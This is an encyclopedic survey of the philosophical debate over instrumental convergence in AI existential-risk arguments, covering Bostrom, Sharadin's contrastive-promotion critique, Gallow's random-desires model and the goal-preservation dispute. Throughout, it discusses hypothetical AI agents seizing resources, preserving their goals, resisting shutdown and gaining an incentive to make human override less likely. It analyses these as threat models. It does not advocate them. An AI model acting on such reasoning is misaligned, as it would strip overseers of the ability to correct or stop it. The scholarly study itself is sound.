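# Nathaniel Sharadin and the philosophical debate over instrumental convergence in AI risk arguments

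## Bostrom's argument and the step each critic disputes

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue some of the same means, such as survival and resources, even if their final goals differ greatly, because those means serve a very wide range of final goals. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the thesis in 2012 and gave it a large role in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where it helps explain how a machine far more capable than people could endanger humanity without anyone having given it a hostile aim. It has since become a standard premise in arguments that advanced AI poses an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster.

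Nathaniel Sharadin, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, argues in *Promotionalism, orthogonality, and instrumental convergence* (2024) that the premise lacks support. He wrote most of the paper during a fellowship at the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit research organisation. J. Dmitri Gallow also drafted a critique of the same thesis there.

### The two theses

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. Because an agent can use that skill to pursue any end, he argues that almost any level of intelligence can in principle be combined with almost any final goal. He calls this the orthogonality thesis. A machine's sole final goal might be to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay or to calculate digits of pi. He allows some exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory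 to hold a complicated goal, and an agent that urgently wants to be unintelligent may not remain intelligent for long. The thesis is only about which combinations are possible, not how hard it would be to build a machine with a given goal, though Bostrom thinks the pi calculator would be easier to build than a machine with human-like values.

An instrumental reason is a reason to do something because doing it promotes one of the agent's goals. In his instrumental convergence thesis, Bostrom claims that almost all agents share a few such reasons. He lists five things that would raise an agent's chances of success across many goals and many situations: staying in existence, keeping its present final goals, becoming more intelligent, improving its technology and acquiring resources. He infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue these things.

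The agent that calculates digits of pi has an open-ended goal, since there is always another digit. More matter and energy would let it build more computers and calculate more digits. If someone switched it off or rewrote its goal, the count of digits would stop growing, so it has a reason to prevent both, even if it doesn't value survival for its own sake. Bostrom remarks in a footnote that human beings might be threats to such an agent and are certainly physical resources.

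Bostrom extends the reasoning to goals that look modest. Suppose an agent wants only to make 32 paperclips and maximises expected utility, meaning it always chooses the act whose possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, score highest by its own standard. Once it has made the paperclips, it can use further resources to check repeatedly that they meet the specification. Each check adds less expected utility than the one before. Still, the agent will keep checking and acquiring resources if doing so sacrifices nothing it cares about and no other act has a higher expected utility.

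Bostrom does not think this holds in every case. His case is strongest for a superintelligence that has no serious rivals and can send self-copying probes into space with little effort. For an agent without such technology, extra resources may not be worth the effort of acquiring them, and a latecomer may find them already taken.

Bostrom's case for danger depends on both orthogonality and convergence. If orthogonality is true, nobody can assume that a superintelligence will have benign goals, and convergence implies that even pointless goals are little comfort, because pursuing almost any goal involves dangerous means. Without convergence, a superintelligent pi calculator might run on one computer and want no more. If orthogonality were false and great intelligence brought good values with it, superintelligent agents would gather resources for ends that people could welcome. Bostrom adds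 that good behaviour in a superintelligent pi calculator would be no guarantee of safety. If it cooperates with people because cooperation yields the most digits of pi, it will stop when it finds that destroying them would yield more.

An AI could have a motive to take over resources without being able to do so. John Danaher's blog post *Bostrom on Superintelligence 3* (2014) therefore adds a third thesis, about the advantages of the first superintelligence to appear. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an argument map from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT), likewise includes a premise that an early superintelligence would be able to take control of any resources on Earth, including humans.

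Gallow, in *Instrumental Convergence?*, quotes the conclusion from the 2014 book that the "default outcome of the creation of machine superintelligence is existential catastrophe". He also points out how much Bostrom hedges this claim. Bostrom never lays out a careful argument for it, writes that "we can begin to see the outlines of an argument for fearing" it, and marks most of what he says as speculative. The 2012 paper makes a milder claim. It warns against blithely assuming that a pi calculator would leave human interests alone, and a critic could show that catastrophe is not the default outcome without refuting that warning.

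### Can a superintelligence have any goal?

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept both premises of the argument they examine but deny that its conclusion follows. Their version does not use convergence as a premise. It combines orthogonality with what they call the singularity claim, that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. They argue that the singularity claim relies on general intelligence, the kind humans have but to a greater degree, while orthogonality concerns only instrumental intelligence, the ability to find ways to a given goal. If "intelligence" changes meaning between the premises, the argument is invalid.

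They think the argument still fails if "intelligence" keeps the same meaning throughout. If it means general intelligence, the machine could reflect on a goal like counting sand and give it up, as people sometimes give up theirs. A machine with only instrumental intelligence may be no more of a threat than AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go better than any human but has no information about anything beyond the board. They still expect that such a system could cause very significant damage if it were badly designed or used.

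Leonard Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, replies that being able to reconsider a goal does not give an agent a motive to change it. A superintelligence might be able to answer every question about what it ought to do. But if its only final goal is to make paperclips, it has no reason to act on those answers, since changing its goal would mean fewer paperclips. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of arguments for catastrophic risk, object to Müller and Cannon that many people in history have threatened large parts of humanity without engaging in the kind of self-examination that was supposed to stop them.

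Dung also responds to an argument from metaethics. Its premises are that there are objective moral truths, that a superintelligence would know them, and that anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something is thereby motivated to do it, a view called moral internalism. Together they seem to imply that a superintelligence would be motivated to act well. Dung answers that internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement. If a machine uttered "killing is wrong" and then turned everyone into paperclips, internalism would imply only that it had not made a genuine moral judgement, which, Dung observes, "is not comforting".

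His positive evidence comes from reinforcement learning, in which developers specify a reward and the system learns to maximize it. Developers can train skilled systems on nearly any reward, including silly ones; some game-playing programs have learned to circle endlessly for points. Dung leaves open whether training on any reward could also produce broad real-world competence, and whether the point applies to systems trained in other ways.

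Dung replies to Müller and Cannon that a superintelligence would not normally revise its goals, because keeping them is a convergent means, one of the five on Bostrom's list. The orthogonality thesis requires only that a clever agent could keep a bad goal. But Dung's expectation that such agents usually would keep their goals depends on instrumental convergence, so a successful attack on that part of the convergence thesis would also weaken his reply.

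Sharadin stays out of this dispute. He assumes the orthogonality thesis, that there are no restrictions in principle on what intelligent agents may want, and attacks only the inference from it. He argues that nothing alarming follows about what such agents have reason to do. If he is right, the thesis may still be true, so a defence of it like Dung's does not answer his objection.

### Utility maximisers and runaway growth

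Bostrom's paperclip agent maximises expected utility, and a common argument for expecting a capable AI to do the same appeals to coherence. On this argument, if an agent's choices cannot be represented as maximising expected utility, a clever trader could lead it through a series of deals that leaves it worse off for certain. A highly capable AI would avoid such exploitation, the argument continues, so it would behave like a utility maximiser. Adam Bales sets out this argument in detail in *Will AI avoid exploitation?* and concludes that it fails. Bostrom grants something close to part of the objection, noting that an agent that does not expect to meet savvy bookmakers may lose little by having some incoherent beliefs.

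Some writers start earlier in the argument and ask whether advanced AI needs goals at all. Bales and colleagues report Eric Drexler's view that people can and should build very capable systems without goals in the relevant sense. They contrast it with Joseph Carlsmith's argument that pursuing goals is so useful for complicated work that developers will either build it in or produce it by accident in training.

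David Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* concerns how quickly AI would become superintelligent. The idea he opposes goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Thorstad argues that defenders of the hypothesis have given too little support for its assumptions about growth. If good ideas become harder to find as a field advances, a self-improving system faces harder problems at each round, and its progress need not accelerate.

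If this objection succeeded, it would rule out one route to overwhelming power but leave the convergence thesis intact. The danger might also remain, because Bales and colleagues describe two ways AI systems could gain power without being far cleverer than people. Developers could run so many cooperating copies that the systems gain power through their numbers, or people could hand over control because the systems are useful, as when an army lets AI fly its drones.

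### The convergence thesis itself

The other critics dispute convergence, each at a different point. Sharadin objects that no existing account of what it is to promote a goal supports the dangerous form of the thesis. Gallow models an agent with randomly sampled desires and finds only weak biases, and only towards some of the means on Bostrom's list. Rhys Southan, Ward and Semler, in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), deny that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. Thorstad, in separate work on power-seeking, says an argument is still needed to show that agents would pursue such means far enough to disempower humanity.

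A reader can accept some of these objections and reject others, because the means on the list differ. Bales and colleagues mention Peter Salib, who doubts only self-improvement, since an AI may be unable to control the goals of its improved successor and so may see the improvement as a risk. They also discuss a worry Ben Goertzel raises about both of Bostrom's theses. Goertzel's worry is that safety depends on the goals future systems actually have, which developers' intentions and training methods will constrain. A thesis about all possible goals could therefore be true and still have little bearing on the machines people build.

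### Where the papers appeared

Four of these papers appeared in the same issue of *Philosophical Studies*, volume 182, number 7 (2025): Sharadin's, Bales's on exploitation, Thorstad's on the singularity hypothesis, and Gallow's, by then titled *Instrumental divergence*. The Dutch library catalogue Digitale Bibliotheek lists them among the issue's 22 articles. This is the journal's special issue on AI safety, as William D'Alessandro describes it in his own contribution, *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*. Its editors were Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, a co-author of the survey, and Dan Hendrycks. CAIS published their call for papers in June 2023, six days after posting Gallow's draft.

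CAIS invited philosophers to work on the concepts of AI safety through its fellowship, and it counts the special issue and eighteen papers among its fellows' work. Hendrycks, one of the issue's editors, is a founder of CAIS. Two of the more sceptical papers on instrumental convergence thus came out of a programme run by people who take catastrophic risk from AI very seriously.

The paper by Southan, Ward and Semler belongs to a different collection. John-Stewart Gordon and David Gunkel are editing a second special issue of *Philosophical Studies*, on the related subject of superintelligent robots. Gordon (2025), in *Special Issue Superintelligent Robots*, extended the submission deadline to the end of October 2025, by which time the AI safety issue was complete.

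## Sharadin's objection: what it takes to promote a goal

Sharadin does not deny that all agents could share a reason whatever they want. If a magic button instantly achieved one of the presser's goals, he notes, every agent would have an instrumental reason to press it. Philosophers have often relied on milder versions of this idea. John Rawls, for instance, argued that people choosing principles of justice would all want certain "primary goods", whatever their conception of a good life. Sharadin observes that such arguments usually end somewhere pleasant, with reasons to cooperate or to help one another. Bostrom's does not. Sharadin reconstructs it in three lines:

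1. A superintelligent agent has an instrumental reason to go after extreme amounts of physical resources if, and only if, doing so promotes one of its goals.
2. Going after extreme amounts of physical resources promotes a superintelligent agent's goals, almost whatever they are.
3. So almost any superintelligent agent has an instrumental reason to go after extreme amounts of physical resources.

The argument is valid, but Sharadin disputes line 2. He accepts line 1, which applies a view that almost all philosophers hold. For example, someone who wants to stay dry has a reason to open an umbrella, unless it is full of holes. Sharadin also accepts that the reason in line 3 would be dangerous, since an agent collecting resources on that scale might deny people access to them.

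Line 2 is intuitive because energy is useful for nearly everything, and an agent with more than it needs can sell the surplus to buy whatever it lacks. Sharadin shares this intuition, but he thinks intuition is a poor basis for a conclusion that might lead people to stop building such machines. So he asks what it means to promote a goal. He finds two families of answers in the literature and argues that neither supports line 2.

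### Raising the probability of a goal

On the probabilistic account, an act promotes a goal if it makes the goal more likely to be achieved than it would be on some baseline. Bostrom seems to have something like this in mind when he writes of means that "increase the chances" of a goal's being realized. The right baseline is difficult to find.

Mark Schroeder compares the act with doing nothing. Sharadin imagines an academic, Artie, who will get a job at Princeton only if he does nothing further about his application. Doing nothing guarantees him the job, but it can't make the job more likely than doing nothing does, so on this baseline it doesn't promote his goal. Stephen Finlay instead compares the act with not performing it. Suppose an email to either the department chair or the dean would get Artie the job, and he would write to the dean if he didn't write to the chair. Writing to the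 chair guarantees him the job, but he would be just as likely to get it if he didn't write to the chair, so on Finlay's baseline writing to the chair doesn't promote his goal either.

Eden Lin's baseline is the goal's probability just before the act. Sharadin tests it on Artie's later bid for tenure, with these numbers:

| Publication plan | Chance that Artie adopts it | Chance of tenure if he does |
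|---|---|---|
| Regular | .88 | .95 |
| Sporadic | .10 | .75 |
| None | .02 | .001 |

Before Artie chooses a plan, his chance of tenure is .88 × .95 + .10 × .75 + .02 × .001, or about .911. If he begins to publish sporadically, it falls to .75. On Lin's baseline, publishing sporadically therefore counts against his goal, even though publishing nothing would give him almost no chance of tenure. Sharadin calls this absurd. Artie has more reason to publish regularly, but he surely has some reason to publish sporadically. Publishing sporadically counts against his goal on this baseline only because he was so likely to publish regularly.

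The example adapts one about a marathon runner in Sharadin and Dellsén's *Promotion as Contrastive Increase in Expected Fit* (2019). They give up the search for a single baseline. On their view, an act promotes a goal only relative to a specific alternative, and it does so if the goal is more likely given the act than given the alternative. Publishing sporadically promotes Artie's goal compared with not publishing at all, but not compared with publishing regularly. Writing to the chair rather than the dean makes no difference, but if emailing the college president would ruin his chances, writing to the chair rather than the president promotes getting the job. When people say that an act promotes a goal without naming an alternative, the conversation usually makes the alternative obvious.

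Snedegar (2013), in *Contrastive Reasons and Promotion*, had already treated reasons as contrastive. A friend's birthday is a reason to bake her a chocolate cake rather than a meatloaf, but not rather than a lemon cake. If promotion is contrastive and instrumental reasons depend on promotion, then those reasons are contrastive too.

### Extreme resources rather than what?

On the contrastive account, line 2 is incomplete without a stated alternative. Sharadin illustrates this with a man called Brett, who is more likely to get almost whatever he wants if he cooks and eats people rather than poison. Leaving out the poison makes it sound as if Brett has a standing reason to be a cannibal, when the comparison only implies that he is a danger if he has nothing else to eat but people and poison.

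If the alternative to extreme resources is no resources at all, line 2 is very plausible, but the matching reason is dangerous only where an agent must choose between extreme resources and none. Sharadin expects superintelligent agents to face that choice rarely, if ever. He says people could even prevent it entirely by giving every agent, including artificial ones, a basic income that covers moderate needs. He offers this as an objection rather than a safety policy, since Bostrom's danger was supposed to arise in a wide range of situations and a basic income should not be enough to remove it.

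If the alternative is moderate resources, the reason in line 3 would be dangerous, assuming people can live safely alongside moderate but not extreme acquisition. But line 2 would then be false of many goals. Someone who wants to buy a stick of gum at the corner store is as likely to succeed with one dollar as with a million, and someone who wants to belong to the middle class should avoid having a million dollars. Sharadin concludes that there is no reason to expect any alternative to make both line 2 true and the reason in line 3 dangerous.

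Sharadin recognises that a few exceptions would not refute Bostrom, whose thesis covers a wide range of goals rather than every possible one. A defender could therefore answer that most goals a superintelligence is likely to have do call for extreme resources. Sharadin replies that nobody has given a reason to believe this, and he cites Gallow for the claim that sampling goals at random does not produce that result. He adds that the answer abandons Bostrom's strategy of reaching an alarming conclusion while staying agnostic about what the agent wants. This second reply seems too quick, and weaker than the first, because "almost whatever" is already a claim about proportions, which someone could defend without knowing any particular agent's goal. No critic appears to have raised this problem in print.

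### Matching the world to the goal

The other family of accounts explains promotion by fit, the degree to which the world matches the content of a goal. Sharadin proposed this account himself in 2015 to complement the probabilistic one. It covers goals that nobody can fully achieve. An agent whose goal is to achieve nothing cannot succeed, because success would be an achievement, so no act can raise her probability of success above zero. But she can bring the world closer to what she wants by frustrating her other goals. Fit also explains why someone who wants to count all the grains of sand on a beach makes progress with each grain she counts, since each one improves the match.

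Extra resources do not improve fit in the same direct way. If a millionaire who wants gum gains another dollar, the world matches his gum goal exactly as well as before. Sharadin generalises that unless a goal's content involves extreme resources, a world in which the agent has them matches the goal no better. A defender might say that resources would make the sand counter more likely to finish, perhaps by giving her more time. Sharadin answers that this relies on the probabilistic account again, which requires a named alternative.

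One objection, which has no published source, concerns how much of an act's aftermath counts towards fit. If an agent that calculates digits of pi seizes resources and uses them to calculate another trillion digits, the resulting world matches its goal better, even though resources are not part of the goal. Sharadin's 2015 account measures the fit between a goal and an act's causal upshot, which would seem to include those digits. The account that he and Dellsén ultimately defend averages the fit of an act's possible outcomes, weighted by their probability, and compares the result with the same average for the alternative. Sharadin holds that his objections to the contrastive argument also apply to this combined view. They do apply in the gum example, but that example doesn't help with an open-ended goal like calculating pi, where more digits always mean better fit, so he needs another argument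 for such goals.

### Having resources and pursuing them

In one of his two replies about open-ended goals, Sharadin supposes for the sake of argument that pursuing extreme resources does promote such goals. An agent with such a goal would then be frightening, but nothing would follow about superintelligent agents in general unless most of them had open-ended goals, which Bostrom has not shown. This is a fair answer to line 3 as Sharadin words it. It is weaker against the passage he draws that line from, where Bostrom discusses calculating pi, making paperclips and counting sand, and warns about "an agent with such a final goal". Sharadin's supposition grants much of that narrower warning.

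In his other reply, Sharadin withdraws the concession. He writes that he would happily possess many millions of dollars but would rather not pursue them. Extreme resources are harder to pursue than moderate ones, and some ways of failing could be worse than anything that might go wrong in a modest attempt. So trying to get more resources may not help an agent with an open-ended goal, even if having more always would.

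Gallow makes the same distinction in *Instrumental Divergence*. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, given the time it would take and the chance of failure. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, calls the claim that certain things would raise an agent's chances of achieving its goal Goal Realization, and the claim that agents are likely to pursue those things Goal Pursuit. He separates them for a different reason. Money would serve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. This reason applies only to an agent with several goals, whereas the costs and risks that Sharadin and Gallow describe could restrain an agent with only one.

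The risk of failure can give an agent reason not to seek extreme resources, but only if failure is likely enough. Suppose, for illustration, that a goal has a .6 chance of being achieved if the agent settles for moderate resources, a .9 chance if it obtains extreme ones, and a .1 chance if it tries for extreme ones and fails. If the attempt succeeds with probability p, the goal's overall chance is .9p + .1(1 − p), which exceeds .6 only when p is above .625. Trying would therefore lower the goal's chance to .5 if the attempt had an even chance of success, but raise it to .74 if the attempt had a .8 chance.

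The two agents can want the same thing and differ only in ability. The distinction between having something and pursuing it therefore blocks a general inference from "useful" to "worth pursuing", but it does least to block that inference for the agent in Bostrom's strongest case, a superintelligence with no serious rivals. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, also finds convergence more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

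Gallow partly answers this by arguing that a cost is something an agent does not want, so anyone who assumes that resources will cost a superintelligence little is assuming something about its desires. If the orthogonality thesis is true, that assumption is unjustified. His answer works well for costs such as time and effort, which matter only to an agent that minds them, but it does not help with the probability of success, which depends on the agent's abilities and on who resists it.

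### Spare resources as insurance

The gum example seems less secure once the buyer allows for bad luck. The price may have gone up, or a thief may take his only dollar on the way to the store. On the contrastive account, an act promotes a goal even if it makes the goal only slightly more likely than the alternative would. Bostrom's paperclip agent keeps checking its work to get small improvements of this kind. If surplus resources always made success slightly more likely, line 2 might be true of almost every goal, even with moderate resources as the alternative.

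A result in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI might cause a catastrophe, supports part of this objection. If an agent gains new options without giving anything up, and its old options keep their value, the best result it can expect does not get worse. But it may not get better, and promoting a goal requires an improvement. The paper also notes that, in practice, acquiring options can take time and provoke responses. Sharadin's buyer wants gum right now, and earning a million dollars first would make him late. Gallow describes a similar agent, whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. The insurance objection is strongest when the goal has no deadline and the agent can acquire resources easily and safely.

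Sharadin could accept that such reasons exist and still deny that they matter much. In a footnote he says they are probably extremely weak in most cases, though his main argument, like most of the literature, ignores their weight. He also expects that an agent with a reason to acquire extreme resources will have strong reasons to acquire moderate ones. He cites his companion paper, *How Strong Are The Instrumental Reasons to Destroy Humanity?*, for the claim about weakness. His bibliography dates it to 2024 without naming a journal. No public copy seems to be available, so readers cannot yet assess its argument.

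Even a very weak reason can settle a choice if nothing weighs against it, as it does for the paperclip agent. The weakness of a reason is reassuring only if the agent also has a stronger reason for restraint, such as the scruples that keep Thorstad from robbing the bank. Whether an AI would have such a reason depends on its goals.

### Which options does the agent have?

Sharadin treats a forced choice between everything and nothing as rare, which assumes that moderate resources are usually available. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, replying to critics of their work on how humanity might survive powerful AI, describe conditions in which they might not be. People might constantly destroy AI systems and replace them with better models, take the proceeds of the systems' labour and frustrate most of their goals. They think that a desire for power or survival would be more likely to lead to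 catastrophe under such conditions. An agent treated this way might also be unable to keep even modest resources, and the forced choice would then become common. The danger would still depend on circumstances, partly on how people treat AI systems, which fits Sharadin's view that a contrastive reason is harmless in some situations and dangerous in others.

Comparing options in pairs also raises a question, because an agent with ten possible acts has to choose among all ten. Sharadin and Dellsén allow the alternative to be a set of acts, but they leave open how to decide which acts belong in it. Suppose the agent ranks every available act by how likely it makes the goal. That ranking includes all the pairwise comparisons, and the agent will try for extreme resources only if doing so ranks first. If the agent could also seek moderate resources, the fact that extreme resources beat none does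 not settle its choice.

Sharadin reports an anonymous referee's observation that Luke Elson's rival probabilistic account, which does not make promotion contrastive, also seems to undermine Bostrom's conclusion, because pursuing extreme resources typically won't outrank everything else an agent could do. He does not develop the point, for lack of space. If the referee is right, a defender of Bostrom gains little by rejecting the contrastive account. But the objection then depends less on the theory of promotion than the paper's structure suggests. It depends mostly on the claim that, for many goals, trying for extreme resources is no better than trying for moderate ones. Whether that is true depends on what agents want and what they can do.

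### Who has cited the paper

Sharadin's article, which the University of Hong Kong's repository dates to 21 October 2024, has received little published response. In June 2025 Tarsney cited it in a footnote as a sceptical view of convergence arguments in general, but his main text discusses Gallow and Thorstad instead. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) listed Sharadin in a footnote, alongside Gallow and Southan, Ward and Semler, as "pushback" against the argument that convergence would lead AI systems to resist being switched off, but did not discuss Sharadin's argument there.

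Gallow has had more attention. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which builds on the convergence thesis in an argument about human override of AI, names him as an opponent and answers him. Cappelen and colleagues cite him and Tarsney on the strength of convergence arguments. No one seems to have published a detailed reply to Sharadin's argument about promotion. One reason may be that Gallow and Tarsney both use expected utility, which lets them compare an agent's options without first settling what it is to promote a goal.

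## Gallow on random desires, and the dispute over goal preservation

Sharadin asks whether an agent has any reason at all to acquire extreme resources, while Gallow asks what the agent is likely to do. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and asks which acts people should expect her to choose if they know nothing about her desires. The two questions can have different answers because an agent can have a reason to do something and still be very unlikely to do it.

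Gallow assumes that Sia maximises expected utility, and he counts an act as convergent if she is more likely to choose it than she would be if she picked at random. With four acts to choose from, the chance must be above one in four. He finds that only one of Bostrom's five means, keeping one's present goals, tends to meet even this weak standard.

### A model of ignorance about desires

A "world" in this model is a complete way that history might go, for all Sia knows. Her desires are a function D that gives each world W a number D(W), which is higher the better W satisfies her. The expected utility of an act A is the sum, over all worlds, of D(W) × P_A(W), where P_A(W) is the probability of W on the supposition that she performs A.

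Gallow represents ignorance about D by spreading probability over all such functions, subject to three conditions. First, every D(W) has the same expected value, μ, so nobody expects one world to satisfy Sia better than another. Second, each D(W) is as likely to be a given amount above μ as below it. Third, the values are independent, so learning how much Sia likes one world gives no information about how much she likes any other. He calls desires that meet these conditions randomly sampled.

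For most of his results, Gallow also assumes that each world includes Sia's choice of act, so no world could result from two different acts. He assumes this because she may care about the choice itself. If she wants to calculate digits of pi, she may not want to take a break to repurpose humanity's atoms, and a model that left her choice out of the worlds would exclude that possibility.

### A single decision

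According to Proposition 3, for any two acts A and B with different expected consequences, Sia is exactly as likely to prefer A to B as to prefer B to A. The difference between their expected utilities is a weighted sum of independent values, each symmetrically distributed about the same mean, so it is as likely to be positive as negative. This holds even when A is gathering resources and B is dancing the Macarena.

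When there are three or more acts, however, some may be more likely than others to be the best. Suppose one act would certainly bring about a particular world, while another would bring about one of a hundred worlds, each equally likely. The expected utility of the certain act is the value of its one world, which may be far above or below μ. The expected utility of the uncertain act is an average of a hundred values, so the highs and lows mostly cancel out and it is probably close to μ. The certain act is therefore more likely than the uncertain one to be either the best or the worst of several acts.

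Proposition 4 states this for values that are normally distributed with the same mean and standard deviation σ. The expected utility of A then has a standard deviation of σ‖P_A‖, where ‖P_A‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities P_A(W). This quantity is 1 for the certain act and 0.1 for the act with a hundred possible results. The larger it is, the more likely Sia is to choose the act, so she is biased towards acts that leave less to chance. The bias can be small. In Gallow's illustration, her probabilities of choosing each of three acts are about 38, 33 and 29 per cent.

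According to Proposition 5, Sia has at least a 1/2^(n−1) chance of choosing any given act in a decision with n acts, which is 25 per cent for three acts and 12.5 per cent for four. The chance is lowest for an act whose expected utility is almost certain to be close to μ. Sia chooses such an act only if the expected utility of every other act falls below μ, and each has a 1/2 probability of doing so.

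Gallow doubts that Bostrom's means generally leave less to chance. Sia can't know in advance what she would choose after becoming more intelligent, so self-improvement seems to leave more to chance. Killing everyone might make the later future more predictable, but a plan to do so could depend at each stage on how people responded. He adds that one act can be more likely than another without being likely. Someone picking a number between one and a billion is more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but very unlikely to pick either.

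The minimum is higher when Sia has fewer options. If destroying humanity were one of three acts open to Sia, the model would give it a chance of at least 25 per cent. With twenty acts, the minimum falls to about one in half a million. Getting a probability of catastrophe from the model therefore requires specifying how many options a superintelligence has and how many of them are catastrophic. Gallow knows of no natural way to assign probabilities to the decisions Sia might face, and he doesn't try. His results weaken one argument for expecting catastrophe but give little reason to expect safety.

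### Decisions in sequence

Resources and survival are useful mainly for what an agent does later, so the important cases involve more than one choice. Philosophers disagree about how a rational agent should make a series of choices. A "resolute" agent picks a complete plan at the start and sticks to it. A "sophisticated" agent predicts what it will choose at each later stage and chooses accordingly. The results about single acts apply directly to a resolute agent's plans.

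In Gallow's case about changing desires, Sia will later choose between two prizes, a and b. She can adopt new desires that will make her choose a, or keep her present desires and choose whichever prize she now prefers. She is therefore comparing the value of changing her desires and getting a with the larger of two other values, those of keeping her desires and getting a or b, even if she cares about the change itself. Gallow concludes that she is more than 50 per cent likely to keep her desires. If the three values have the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the highest, so the chance is 2/3.

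The result does not hold in every decision. Suppose Sia wants only to press the left of two buttons as often as possible, but pressing it will make her want only to press the right one. She can't press the left button even once without giving up her desire to press it. In a comment on his draft, Gallow distinguishes not wanting one's desires changed from wanting to retain them. If Sia died, she would fail to retain her desires without having changed them, so the bias he found against change is not a bias towards survival.

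In a case called "Take or Wait?", Sia is offered a different prize each day. She can take it, which ends the game, or wait for the next one. Suppose there are ten prizes, she must take one, and the prizes' values all have the same distribution. The first prize has a one in ten chance of being her favourite, so she will wait with probability 0.9. Gallow infers a general bias towards choices that allow more choices later.

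Gallow uses Russian roulette to show that this isn't a bias towards survival, even though the dead make no choices. At each stage Sia can take a safe option, which keeps her alive and ends the game, or pull the trigger, which has a one-in-six chance of killing her. If she survives, she gets the same choice again. Only one plan takes the safe option immediately, and all the others begin with pulling the trigger. Other things equal, a resolute Sia with normally distributed desires is much more likely to start by pulling the trigger than to take the safe option. A plan to pull it four times would give her less than an even chance of surviving.

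The example depends on a safe option that leaves Sia alive with nothing further to decide. Outside such games, staying alive usually leaves an agent with more choices than dying does, and Gallow grants that survival and having more choices can overlap. But he thinks it is unclear whether wanting more choices would turn Sia against people. People might threaten her future choices, but they also force decisions on her, so she might have fewer choices in a world without them. He concludes that the convergence thesis contains "some grains of truth" but is "mostly false", and that the biases he found do not by themselves make catastrophe the default outcome.

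### Are random desires the right test?

Readers of the draft Gallow posted in June 2023 raised several objections. One reader argued that Proposition 3 compares the wrong things when applied to plans. Suppose an agent has a million turns in which to make small edits to the world, and one possible first move is to improve its technology, which makes every later edit ten times as large. Between any one plan that begins with the improvement and any one that doesn't, Sia is equally likely to prefer either. But nearly all the plans that come out best overall could still begin with the improvement, which is what the reader took convergence to mean.

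Gallow replied that two opposing biases apply in such a case. If an early move opens up more choices, more plans will include it, but those plans may also leave more to chance. He had no idea which bias would be stronger. The reader then removed both by stipulating that the agent knows exactly what each act will do and that the improvement leaves the number of available acts unchanged.

On Gallow's assumptions, the improvement would then have no advantage. If the value of each complete history is independent of the others, a history with large edits is no more likely to be excellent than one with small edits. Large edits help only if Sia values similar histories similarly, because small edits then leave her with roughly what she already had, while large ones might get her something much better. So this objection works only if the independence condition is false.

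Other readers rejected the independence condition, which is hard to defend. An agent that wants a quart of milk delivered will not value a world very differently because one pebble on Mars has moved. Dropping the condition might therefore restore some convergence on technology and resources, but nobody in the exchange worked out how much.

A more basic objection is that trained systems do not have random desires. Gallow acknowledges that if developers train Sia for a task, she is more likely to want to perform it than to have any other particular desire. He calls this a fair concern but sets it aside. When readers questioned his distribution, he answered that it was the most natural one he could find and that he was trying to be charitable to Bostrom, and he asked critics to propose a better one. One reader held that the only non-arbitrary choice is the distribution of goals that actual training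 produces. That reader agreed with Gallow's conclusion, because it is far from obvious that training produces the dangerous kind of goal.

Gallow treats random sampling as the natural consequence of the orthogonality thesis, but that thesis is about which goals are possible, not which are likely. Gallow's results therefore count most against arguments from the variety of possible minds, and much less against predictions about systems trained in a particular way. For the same reason, Sharadin's appeal to Gallow helps him against the claim that most possible goals require extreme resources, but not against the claim that most of the goals AI systems are likely to have require them.

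*The Veto Variable* tries to avoid distributions altogether. It argues that if people might override an agent, the agent can expect to achieve less of its goal, almost whatever that goal is. The argument excludes goals that depend on the overseers' own welfare, and agents that think an override might correct their mistakes. Every other agent is better off, all else equal, if an override is less likely. The paper concedes that this establishes an incentive but does not predict what the agent will do. Gallow could accept such an incentive and still ask how often it would outweigh everything else the agent wants.

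### The timing problem

Gallow's analysis supports goal preservation more than any other item on Bostrom's list. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler deny that instrumental rationality requires even goal preservation. They distinguish means-rationality, which is taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. Bostrom's thesis relies only on means-rationality. They argue that an agent doesn't violate means-rationality by abandoning a goal, because by the time it fails to achieve that goal, it no longer has it.

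One of their examples is Ronya, whose goal is to eat cake when someone presents it to her. On Monday night she decides to abandon this goal, and on Tuesday she declines a slice. On their view, she never fails to achieve a goal she has, because she no longer has the goal when she declines the cake.

A similar idea is well established in the theory of instrumental reason. Way (2010), in *Defending the wide-scope approach to instrumental reason*, defends the view that the requirement to intend the necessary means to one's ends is a requirement either to intend the means or not to intend the end. Someone who plans to catch an early train and knows she needs an alarm can satisfy this requirement by setting the alarm or by giving up the plan.

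In comments on LessWrong, an online forum, Southan stressed how narrow the claim is. He accepts that keeping a goal is usually rational and normally makes an agent more likely to achieve it. He claims only that an AI would not be instrumentally irrational if it dropped its goals, not that it would drop them. This concedes a good deal to Bostrom, whose argument requires only that AIs tend to keep their goals. An agent that could drop a goal without being irrational may still keep it if keeping it is useful and nothing prompts the agent to change.

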